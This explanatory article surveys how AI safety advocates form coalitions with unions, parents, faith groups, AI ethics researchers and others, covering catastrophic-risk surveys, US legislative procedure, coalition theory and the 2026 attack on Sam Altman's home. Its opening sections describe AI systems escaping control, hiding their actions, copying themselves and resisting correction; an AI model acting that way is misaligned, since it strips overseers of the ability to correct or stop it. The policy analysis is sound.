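# Coalitions between AI safety advocates and other groups

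## Who worries about AI catastrophe and whom they might ally with

AI safety advocates are people and organizations whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including the chance that humans lose control of it. They are few, with perhaps a thousand people working on the problem full time, and they lack the votes, money and public standing needed to pass most of the laws they want. Other groups have these resources, and many have their own complaints against AI companies, over jobs, children, copyright, faith, privacy or national security. A partner group is an organization with a different main concern that works with AI safety advocates on a shared demand. Since 2023, such alliances have formed around bills in US state legislatures and Congress, and around calls for international agreements.

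### The feared catastrophe

AI safety advocates use "catastrophic risk" to mean the risk that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People could cause such a disaster on purpose, for instance by using an AI model to design a biological weapon. The AI system itself could also cause one, and concern about this possibility sets these advocates apart. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from over 30 countries and international organizations, defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Advocates worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks.

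Three conditions would all have to hold. The system needs the ability to undermine control, for example by hiding what it does, planning over long periods or copying itself to other computers. It needs a tendency to use that ability. And someone has to deploy it where it has the access to do damage. The tendency could come from a person's instructions, but the more common fear is misalignment, in which training leaves a system with goals that its developers never intended. In a small example described by Bengio and colleagues, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This error was harmless in a game, but the advocates worry about the same kind of error in a system that can resist correction.

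How close this is is still disputed, and the evidence has changed during 2026. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would allow a loss of control. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) pointed to early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems are an imminent concern. It singled out Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, for continuous monitoring.

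Surveys give a rough idea of how widely experts fear an AI catastrophe. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, polled 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, the median answer was a 5% chance of human extinction or something like it, though one of the four wordings of the question drew 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a newer panel, in May and June 2026, about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. Because the two surveys asked different questions, their results do not show a trend. Medians also do not show how much experts disagree. Bengio and colleagues report that some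 experts find extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

AI safety advocates consider even a few percent chance of catastrophe reason enough to act. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts society from the discrimination, lost privacy and threats to labor rights that AI already causes. AI ethics advocates, who put those present harms first, quarreled openly with the safety camp in 2023. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) raises the related objection that regulators with limited resources may neglect harms they can measure today if they overestimate the risk of loss of control. South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control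 in its work, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Who holds the concern, and why they worked quietly

Worry about AI catastrophe spread first among a small circle of researchers and writers, many of them close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces this through web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. Much of it happened outside universities, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts.

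People who worry about AI catastrophe include scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international report. Others work at nonprofits, and 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety advocacy* lists the main American ones. The Secure AI Project concentrates on state bills, the AI Policy Network on Congress and the executive branch, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology on lawsuits. Encode AI, a youth-led group, lobbies both state and federal government. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on their safety practices, and PauseAI and Stop AI hold street protests. Some employees of the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, share the concern. People also move between sectors. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives the example of Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and became chief technology officer of the British government's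 AI Security Institute.

Until about 2023, most of these people avoided public campaigning. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) collected the reasons she had come across for not even trying to slow the technology. One was that if the safety community slowed American companies, less careful developers elsewhere would develop the technology first. Another was that convincing AI professors of the danger seemed almost impossible, and convincing the public even harder. Regulators, some thought, would not understand a technology that did not exist yet. Safety advocates also belonged to the same social world as researchers at the companies, whose goodwill seemed to keep safety on the companies' agenda. Scott Alexander mocked this closeness in the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) by imagining Exxon and Greenpeace as two wings of one "fossil fuel community" who go to the same parties.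 Grace thought many of the reasons were at least partly wrong, and pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies, such as human cloning and nuclear energy.

Publicity looked risky because it might start the race that the advocates wanted to prevent. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* finds some support for this in the history of OpenAI, whose founders were partly motivated by *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller about the dangers of advanced AI. A small expert group can also change its mind more quickly than a mass movement. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* notes that a mass movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, would now be defending an unworkable demand.

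Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists the results of the quiet approach: President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, the British institute, and testing and transparency requirements in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. But President Trump rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act. Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025), in *AI in on the march*, found that the civic response to AI was small, concentrated in rich countries, and divided between concern about present harms and concern about extinction. Some of the most committed insiders have since changed course. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had treated mass persuasion as a distraction for decades, turned to the general public and met Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026.

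### What they want from governments

The demands run from disclosure to outright prohibition, and a partner may accept the first while refusing the last.

Before a model is released, examiners would check whether it can help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, and whether it tends to escape oversight. Dario Amodei, head of the frontier developer Anthropic, argued in June 2026 that the government should treat new models as the Federal Aviation Administration treats new airplanes. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and make such tests mandatory.

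Officials would learn from incident reports when something has gone wrong. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require the largest developers to report catastrophic incidents, publish their safety protocols and protect whistleblowers. The EU also requires incident reporting, but how much the duty covers depends heavily on how the law defines an incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages, and suggests that uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason.

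Outside audits address a weakness of both, which is that companies otherwise assess themselves. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have each frontier developer engage at least one independent evaluator. The Decoder adds that the evaluator could not have financial ties to the company, and that a rating and assignment system would keep developers from seeking out a lenient one. Liability would make a developer pay for certain harms its model causes, which gives it a reason to be careful beforehand.

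California's experience shows that, of these demands, legislators find testing, liability and audits the hardest to accept. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required testing before release and made developers liable for certain harms, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, relied on transparency and whistleblower protection instead. According to 80,000 Hours, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, also gave up third-party audits to keep it moving. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

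The most far-reaching demands are for limits on development itself. Governments could cap the computing power used to train a model, or forbid training superintelligence until scientists know how to control it. Some people ask companies to start voluntarily. In September 2026, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter urging all frontier laboratories to negotiate a common pace of development, which third parties could verify, alongside government action. National limits don't stop developers in other countries, so many advocates also want treaties. Some of these would set red lines, which are AI behaviors or uses that governments agree to prohibit outright.

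### The possible partners

| Group | First concern | What it can bring | Demand most likely to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics researchers and advocates | Bias, surveillance and exploitation by AI already in use | Evidence of present harm, ties to civil rights groups | Outside audits |
| Labor unions and organized tech workers | Jobs, pay, surveillance at work | Members, votes, strikes, knowledge from inside companies | Whistleblower protection |
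| Creative workers and rights holders | Training on their work without consent, loss of income | Famous names, copyright lawyers | Disclosure of how companies train models |
| Religious bodies | Human dignity and moral responsibility | Congregations, moral standing, reach into both parties | Human control over life-and-death decisions |
| Child-safety and family groups | Harm to minors from chatbots and fake sexual images | Parents' testimony, voters in both parties, families who can sue | Liability, testing before release |
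| National security community | Rival states, new weapons, theft of models | Technical intelligence, credibility with officials | Weapons-related testing, protection of model files |
| Anti-monopoly groups | Concentrated corporate power | Legal skill, contacts among regulators | Binding rules in place of self-regulation |
| Civil liberties and privacy groups | Surveillance and misuse of personal data | Experience in court, legislative drafting | Audits, defense of state laws |
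| Open-source developers | Freedom to share open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run | Technical skill, independent scrutiny | Access for outside researchers |
| Residents near data centers and environmental groups | Electricity bills, water, land, emissions | Local votes, crowds at public hearings | Limits on new data centers |

Several of these groups already work together. The Future of Life Institute announced a set of shared principles in March 2026, and *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) counts faith groups, conservative media voices, labor unions and progressive organizations among the participants. Privacy advocates, unions, the Writers Guild of America East and the AI Now Institute, a research group, backed a "People's Action Plan" against the Trump administration's AI agenda. Some partners are well funded. Axios' *New conservative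 group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) reports that the Alliance for a Better Future, which includes the Heritage Foundation and the Family Policy Alliance, planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026.

Other potential allies have legal standing to sue, which AI safety advocates can hardly get for themselves. American federal courts generally hear only plaintiffs who can show a concrete injury, and nobody can sue over an extinction that has not happened. Parents can sue over harm to their children, and by March 2026 at least seven families had filed suits against OpenAI over teen suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations linked to ChatGPT, according to the privacy organization EPIC (2026).

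Framing, the choice of which harm, victim and culprit a message puts first, affects whether a group joins a coalition. An advocate can present the same testing law as protecting children from a careless company or as protecting the country from a stolen weapon design. The choice matters a good deal because extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll that Transformer cites.

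### How American law on AI gets made

State legislatures have acted first. In most states, an ordinary bill needs only simple majorities and the governor's signature. Because developers sell the same models across the country, a rule in California or New York can change what they do everywhere. But Congress can use preemption, a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. The strongest version proposed so far was a moratorium of five or ten years on enforcing state AI laws. A president cannot achieve the same result through an executive order alone, because it directs federal agencies but does not repeal state statutes.

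Getting Congress to act is harder. A bill has to pass both the House of Representatives and the Senate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. One party rarely holds 60 seats, so an AI law usually needs votes from both parties. Certain budget bills can pass with a simple majority, but senators can strike out provisions that have little to do with spending or revenue. Treaties need the consent of two thirds of the senators present.

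The AI industry has a large head start in elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Super PACs are political committees that may spend unlimited money on elections but may not give to candidates. The network supports candidates who favor its pro-AI agenda and opposes those who do not. By spring 2026, it claimed to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer.

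These rules favor groups that want to block a measure. A blocking coalition needs to agree only on what it rejects, and 41 senators can hold up most bills. A union, a church and an AI safety group can all oppose a ban on state AI laws without agreeing on what those laws should contain. A coalition that wants to pass a law or treaty must agree on the text and on what to give up for it. To get a federal AI law, the partners would probably have to accept preemption of state laws, and some would lose more than others. Anthropic's framework would have federal law displace state rules only on the safety functions it covers, and leave child safety and consumer protection to the states. A parents' group could accept that and lose little, but the advocates who worked for SB 53 would be giving up their own law and would need to be sure that the federal one was at least as strict.

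## What a broad coalition gains and what it costs

Partner groups bring votes, contacts and credibility to a campaign for an AI law, and they usually want concessions in return. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much their support raises the chance of passage and how much the concessions weaken the law. Political scientists have studied such trades for decades, though rarely in AI policy, and AI safety advocates disagree about which lessons apply to them.

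### How large a coalition should be

Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle* quotes the political scientist William Riker's rule that people create coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger." Suppose 100 legislators can divide $100 million among themselves by majority vote. If 51 of them stick together, each gets almost $2 million, compared with $1.25 million in a coalition of 80, so the 51 have no reason to admit anyone else. Political scientists call the group of 51 a minimum winning coalition.

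Riker assumed that one side's gain is the other's loss, that members can pay each other, and that everyone has perfect information. The first assumption fits AI safety badly. If a law makes extinction less likely, everyone benefits, and adding a supporter doesn't reduce the benefit to the others. The new supporter may still want something in return, such as a clause in the bill. Advocates also can't know exactly how legislators will vote, so relying on a bare majority is risky.

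A bare majority is riskier still when opponents can respond. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) showed that a larger coalition can be cheaper if the losing side always gets a last chance to buy back votes. Suppose a legislature has nine members who don't care about a bill either way, and opponents can offer them $12 million in total. If supporters recruit only five members, opponents need to win back just one and can offer that person all $12 million. Supporters would have to match that offer for each of the five, which would cost $60 million. If they recruit seven, opponents must win back three and can offer each only $4 million, so supporters need $28 million. Concessions in a bill's text can work like these payments. AI companies can lobby until the final vote and then ask a governor or president for a veto, so safety advocates have reason to want more votes than they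 need to pass a bill.

### What lawmakers learn from a mixed coalition

The variety of a bill's supporters seems to matter more than their number. *Prioritized Interests* (Lorenz, 2017) examined 4,757 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014. For each bill, Lorenz counted the different industries and causes among its supporters and subtracted the number among its opponents. Three drug companies count as one interest, while a health insurer, a doctors' association and a patients' group count as three. Lorenz then estimated how this difference related to a bill's chance of getting attention from a committee, which most bills never get. That attention could mean debating and amending the bill or sending it on to the full chamber.

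Moving from one standard deviation below average diversity to one above, about 18 industries or causes, was associated with a 9.3% increase in the probability of committee attention. The same step in the number of organizations, about 43, was associated with a 10.8% decrease. Lorenz found that campaign contributions had a small and statistically uncertain effect, even per $2.675 million, which is enough for one political action committee to give every member of Congress the legal maximum. The estimates suggest that adding a supporter helps if it represents a new industry or cause and hurts slightly if the coalition already has one like it.

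Lorenz attributes the pattern to the scarcity of committee time. In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz argues that committee chairs prefer bills that can survive the later stages, and that a diverse group of supporters is an early sign that a bill can, because the organizations have ties to different legislators' districts. Diversity mattered more when the two parties shared control of the government and a bill had to satisfy more people. The Republican tax cut of 2017 passed although more organizations opposed it than supported it, since its supporters came from a wider range of interests. The Republican attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act failed that year, and its opponents were more diverse than its supporters.

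These results may overstate what advocates gain by recruiting partners. Diverse groups may tend to support bills that already look promising, and Lorenz could control for only some of the reasons they do so. A bill that gets committee attention may also still be far from passing.

*When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) compared 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. More diverse coalitions were more likely to get what they wanted on issues that attracted many lobbyists, but did worse than uniform ones on issues that attracted few. Junk argues that policymakers worry more about narrow support when many groups are watching, and that outside pressure gives unlike partners a reason to overcome their differences. Without that pressure, Junk argues, the difficulty of working together outweighs the benefit. If the same holds for AI,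 advocates need many partners in a public fight over state AI laws but might do better with a few experts when officials define a reportable incident.

Support from both parties may matter less once agencies start writing the detailed rules. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) studied the comments that organizations signed together on nearly 350 proposed federal rules. Agencies favored coalitions that combined different types of organizations, but did not favor bipartisan coalitions or ones dominated by business interests.

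### What partners can do to a demand

A coalition's variety impresses a committee chair, but it also gives each partner leverage. If a coalition has only one large union or one church network, that partner can threaten to leave unless the bill is changed. Open-source developers might object to limits on releasing model weights, and civil liberties groups might object to a duty to monitor users for signs of weapons work. Each could have good reasons, but if the coalition drops whatever any partner dislikes, it may end up with a bill that every partner supports and that does little about catastrophic risk.

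Some partners want a law for reasons that the others would find embarrassing. Yandle's 1983 article on regulation, *Bootleggers and Baptists*, gives the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support them on moral grounds, which gives the laws a public justification, and bootleggers support them because they can sell illegal alcohol while the legal shops are shut. In AI, a large developer would be like the bootleggers if it backed expensive safety tests because smaller rivals couldn't afford them. The tests could still be worthwhile, but advocates would have to watch who shapes the details. Yandle also expected regulations that result from hard-won political deals to be hard to reform, so a weak AI law with many satisfied backers could be difficult to replace with a better one.

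Partners may also share a word without agreeing on what it means. In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*, Critch (2023) uses "conflationary alliance" for a group that forms because its members use one word for different things. Critch noticed this in about thirty long conversations about consciousness. Almost everyone valued it, but they described different things, including introspection, a sense of purpose, and feeling pleasure and pain, and most were surprised to hear the other answers. Such an alliance grows as its word covers more meanings. Its members also have a reason to avoid defining the word, because a clear definition would split them into factions.

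Critch suggests that "safety" and "alignment" may work this way too, but doesn't argue the case. The interviews were informal, and Critch reported them from memory, so they are weak evidence even about consciousness. Still, the same problem could arise in AI policy. "AI safety" can mean a chatbot that doesn't encourage a teenager to commit suicide, model files that a foreign government can't steal, or a system that humans can still shut down. A parent, a general and an AI researcher could all sign a letter for "safe AI" and discover their disagreement only when someone drafts a bill. They would have less trouble if they agreed on a specific testing requirement and were open about having different reasons for it.

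### The dispute over building a movement

Leicht thinks AI safety advocates should not try to build a popular movement. Movements adapt slowly, partly because members feel betrayed when the demands change. A safety movement would also have trouble measuring success. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to speed limits because they could count deaths, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Since most people don't join for the technical arguments, Leicht expects anger about jobs, inequality or technology companies would gradually take over. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with rules that do little for safety.

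Leicht also fears that a movement would damage the advocates' existing public support, which politicians regard as genuine, and the credibility of their experts. If safety funders pay to organize public support, opponents can dismiss even spontaneous support as artificial, and Trump administration officials already monitor how safety money relates to policy advocacy. Experts would also have to answer for protesters' mistakes. Leicht would prefer separate groups with narrower concerns, such as Encode, which combined its youth advocacy with work on laws against child sexual abuse material. Other groups could do the same for workers or artists.

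Leicht's second proposal, in *A Coalition For The Future*, is much narrower. It is a bargain that people discussed at The Curve, a Berkeley conference for AI researchers, policy experts and technology optimists. Safety advocates would get federal rules for frontier models, and those who want faster AI development would get preemption of state laws. A federal bill would test this exchange in 2026. Both sides understand the technology and expect a lot from it, but they remember fighting over California's SB 1047 and suspect each other of bad faith.

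The people who want a movement doubt that experts can win alone. Alex McCoy, who organizes the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI regardless and that the organized groups that show up will shape the result. The safety community can't match the industry's money and influence, so McCoy wants it to join forces with people who can pressure companies as voters, workers or customers. John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, wants ordinary people to explain the danger to their neighbors. Akshyae Singh, who trains content creators to talk about AI safety, says people in the field rarely try anything without proof that it works. That makes it hard to start broad outreach if nobody has tried it yet.

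Sherman also objects on principle that a small group in San Francisco has no right to decide who hears about a danger to everyone's children. This doesn't fully answer Leicht, who mainly opposes campaigns that funders create and steer. Leicht's claim that movements can't change their demands is also questionable. It rests partly on Brexit, which united people around one goal and left them with little to do afterward. But many of the same voters have since rallied behind Reform UK, whose leader, Nigel Farage, had campaigned for Brexit. A movement can apparently find new demands if the old grievance remains, although the new demands may not be good policy.

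Lorenz's results fit Leicht's separate groups better than a single mass movement. A coalition gains more variety from parents, artists and workers with their own organizations than from thousands of new members in one safety organization, who mostly add numbers. But Lorenz studied which bills get committee attention and did not measure the fear of losing an election, which McCoy hopes to use.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a coalition with as many members and as few demands as possible. *Keep the Coalition Large*, a page on the book's website, advises against combining a ban on superintelligence with positions on AI art, military drones or self-driving cars, and suggests that people who care about those subjects work on them separately. The page draws a comparison to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union saw each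 other as a terrible threat but still set up a direct line to reduce the danger of nuclear war.

Limiting a coalition to a demand about superintelligence keeps partners from diluting that demand, but it gives them little reason to join unless they already fear superintelligence. An illustrators' union, for example, gets no help with copyright from a coalition that takes no position on AI art. The approach therefore suits a public statement better than a long campaign in which a union has to spend its own money and its members' time.

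Some advocates go further and think prominent safety figures should avoid unrelated politics altogether. If someone warns that AI could kill everyone and then spends the week arguing about housing or the Middle East, listeners may doubt the warning, and those who disagree with the speaker's politics may stop listening. But it is hard to decide which issues are unrelated. Advocates who think catastrophe would begin with a few people using AI to seize power consider inequality of power part of AI safety, although to others it sounds like ordinary left-wing politics.

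### Whether to lead with extinction

People are more willing to act on nearer harms. The Social Change Lab, a research group, tested this in March 2026 in a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults, who read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, with environmental harm set at 100, job loss scored 58 and human extinction 14. The result matches the polls in which extinction comes last among people's concerns, though Americans might respond differently.

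Transformer quotes McCoy as calling jobs, surveillance, children and data centers the "symptoms" that will bring people to protests. McCoy sees the underlying problem as a few investors and executives gathering enormous power without any restraint. Someone who accepts this account can start with a parent's worry about chatbots and move on to loss of control, treating both as results of the same problem. Leading with extinction, by contrast, puts off people who care about AI's present harms but think the extinction argument is wrong or that it helps companies advertise how powerful their products are.

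Advocates who prefer to lead with extinction worry that people who hear about chatbots and layoffs tend to picture a somewhat better chatbot, when the advocates mean a system that could outmaneuver governments. An international halt to AI development looks absurd unless the audience understands that they mean such a system. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that talk of extinction raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate problems, which is some evidence against the common complaint that it distracts from present harms.

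Advocates who start with nearer harms mislead people if they conceal their main reason for supporting a bill, or if they present it as child protection when it would do little for children. They can avoid misleading anyone by saying plainly that they support a testing law both to protect children and because they fear something worse. How much the public has to understand depends on what advocates are asking for. Voters can support independent testing even if they think extinction is far-fetched, but they are unlikely to accept the sacrifices a worldwide ban on superintelligence would require unless they believe in the danger it is meant to prevent.

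### Blame for radical allies

On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside the company's headquarters. Prosecutors say he threatened to burn down the building and kill everyone inside, and that he carried a list of AI executives' names and addresses. According to Fortune (2026), he also had a manifesto that warned of human extinction. Two days later, police arrested two other people after gunfire near the house, but they reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama.

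Safety groups immediately faced questions. PauseAI said Moreno-Gama had joined its public Discord forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. A separate article in Fortune (2026) says none of the messages explicitly called for violence, though one was flagged as "ambiguous." PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). The Future of Life Institute also condemned the attack.

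Their opponents blamed them for the attack anyway. NonZero Newsletter reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, connected it to the dark outlook of "the Doomers" and said such ideas have consequences. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, singled out the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Altman instead asked both sides of the AI debate to tone down their rhetoric, according to The New World (2026).

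The manifesto links the attack to fear of extinction, but the motive is still unsettled. In July, the defense said Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Moreno-Gama had pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and the court had set a preliminary hearing for August 19. Transformer also reported that people in the AI world quickly condemned the attack, while many social media users outside it joked or cheered. A coalition that reaches out to angry members of the public will include some who think that way.

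Leicht cites research on protest movements suggesting that radicals can help moderates, provided the public sees the two as clearly separate. That separation is hard to establish for AI safety groups that share funders and a history, but organizations can at least cut ties with people who speak recklessly. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman a little over two weeks after appointing him to lead its public engagement, after clips surfaced of him calling burning down the labs a "proper reaction" to the AI race. Sherman said he regretted the wording. Transformer argues instead that organizing people makes violence less likely by giving their anger an outlet. The climate movement grew huge without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. That comparison is encouraging, although climate activists rarely claim that a handful of companies may soon kill everyone.

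### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how these gains and losses can offset each other. Suppose AI safety advocates value their ideal law at 100 and no new law at 0. A narrow coalition writes a strong bill worth 80 that has a 10% chance of passing. A broad coalition makes many concessions, so its bill is worth only 30 but has a 40% chance of passing. Multiplying value by chance gives an expected value of 8 for the narrow coalition's bill and 12 for the broad coalition's.

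| Coalition | Chance of passage | Value of the bill | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10% | 80 | 8 |
| Broad, with support in both parties | 40% | 30 | 12 |
| Broad, after losing one party | 15% | 30 | 4.5 |

The broad coalition does better as long as it keeps the support of both parties. If its other causes turn one party against it, its chance of passing its bill falls to 15% and the narrow coalition does better. The two do equally well when the broad coalition's chance is about 27%, because 27% of its bill's value of 30 is roughly 8, the narrow coalition's expected value. Even with a 40% chance, the broad coalition loses its advantage if concessions reduce its bill's value below 20.

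Losing a party's support matters most in the US Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to advance. In a state like California, where Democrats hold large majorities in both chambers, a coalition could lose the Republicans and still have almost the same chance of passing its bill. A set of partners that would be a bad choice in Washington might therefore be a good one in Sacramento.

Existing state laws can also reverse the result. Suppose either federal bill would displace state laws worth 15 points. The narrow coalition's bill then adds a net 65 points, for an expected value of 6.5, while the broad coalition's adds a net 15, for an expected value of 6. Losing the state laws cancels half of the weaker bill's benefit but less than a fifth of the stronger one's. Advocates who have state laws to protect should therefore be more reluctant to accept a weak federal one.

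### Why blocking is easier than enacting

A blocking coalition avoids most of these drawbacks because its partners don't have to negotiate a text. It doesn't matter much if they mean different things by "safety," because nobody has to write a definition.

Legislative procedure helps them too. A federal bill normally has to pass a committee and a floor vote in each chamber and then be signed by the president. If it had an independent 60% chance at each of these five steps, another invented number, it would become law only about 8% of the time. Opponents need to stop it at only one step. For that reason, Lorenz suggests in LegBranch that interest groups may prefer to oppose changes rather than seek them when control of the government is divided between parties.

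AI safety advocates can use a broad coalition to protect the state laws they have. But most of the rules they want don't exist yet, and companies keep training stronger models while Congress does nothing. Opponents can also bring back a defeated proposal in the next session or attach it to a must-pass bill, so the coalition has to hold together for another vote.

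## AI ethics researchers and advocates

AI ethics advocates and AI safety advocates spent much of 2023, when AI became a major political subject, arguing with each other in public. Yet they look like natural partners. They distrust the same companies, and ethics advocates have spent years documenting what happens when police forces, landlords and employers rely on AI. Those issues also move the public more than extinction does. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) found this again when it tested messages on 1,063 people.

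### The open letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated March 22, 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose the pause if the laboratories would not agree to one. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. Much of the letter should have suited AI ethics advocates, since it called for outside audits, liability for harm and watermarks that identify synthetic media. The first work it cited was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. A "stochastic parrot" is their name for a language model that strings likely words together without understanding them. Gebru and Mitchell had lost their jobs at Google amid a dispute over the paper.

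The four authors rejected the letter. In a reply quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of its recommendations, including watermarks, which they had proposed themselves in 2021, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a summary from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, blames AI's harms on the people and corporations that deploy it and urges regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. The authors also attacked the Future of Life Institute's longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority, and linked it to dreams of colonizing space and creating trillions of digital people. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*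 reported that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute and quoted Mitchell, who called ignoring present harms "a privilege that some of us don't have."

The Future of Life Institute's staff replied in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that they also cared about discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers, and had supported the EU's AI Act. They admitted that they might be wrong about how soon AI would match humans, but thought the consequences would be profound if they were right. Researchers who interviewed some of the letter's signers for *Communications of the ACM* found that many neither expected nor wanted a pause and did not mainly fear extinction. They signed because they thought companies were developing and releasing AI dangerously fast.

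The quarrel widened in May. Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023) announced a letter from 16 women and nonbinary experts, many from the Global South, who complained that journalists relied on wealthy white men from North America and Western Europe to explain the dangers of AI. Three weeks later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signers, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

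Those two names added to the suspicion that talk of extinction served the companies' interests. Hanna and Bender, writing in *Scientific American*, called wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by management software the real threat. A *Nature* editorial made a similar argument. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes it as saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

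Not everyone took a side between present harms and future risks. Gebru and researchers at Google DeepMind both signed a statement against AI harms, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. Alondra Nelson, who had left the Biden administration that February, shared the statement and commented that present harms and uncertain future hazards both needed urgent attention. In an October letter, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, now Encode AI, asked for three US policies to address both present harms and future hazards.

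### What each camp holds against the other

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) collected the complaints of both camps in *Views on AI aren't binary*, while warning that many people fit neither. AI ethics advocates think funders, students and regulators have limited money and attention, and that the safety camp takes too much of it for a speculative danger. They also complain that warnings about all-powerful AI make the products sound impressive. Some critics consider the safety camp too uniform to speak for humanity, since its members are mostly affluent, highly educated white men who are unlikely to be among the first people AI harms. Others trace its ideas to eugenics and use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, longtermism and five related movements. Some of the resentment is personal, because companies that had punished employees for raising concerns about bias later took up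 the safety camp's worries.

AI safety advocates reply that their critics rarely explain why a loss of control is impossible, and often offer insults such as "spicy autocorrect" instead. If a catastrophe is coming, they say, working only on bias is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. They also consider the TESCREAL label unfair because it groups different ideas together. Even if some people who worry about extinction have objectionable beliefs, those beliefs have no bearing on whether an AI system could escape control.

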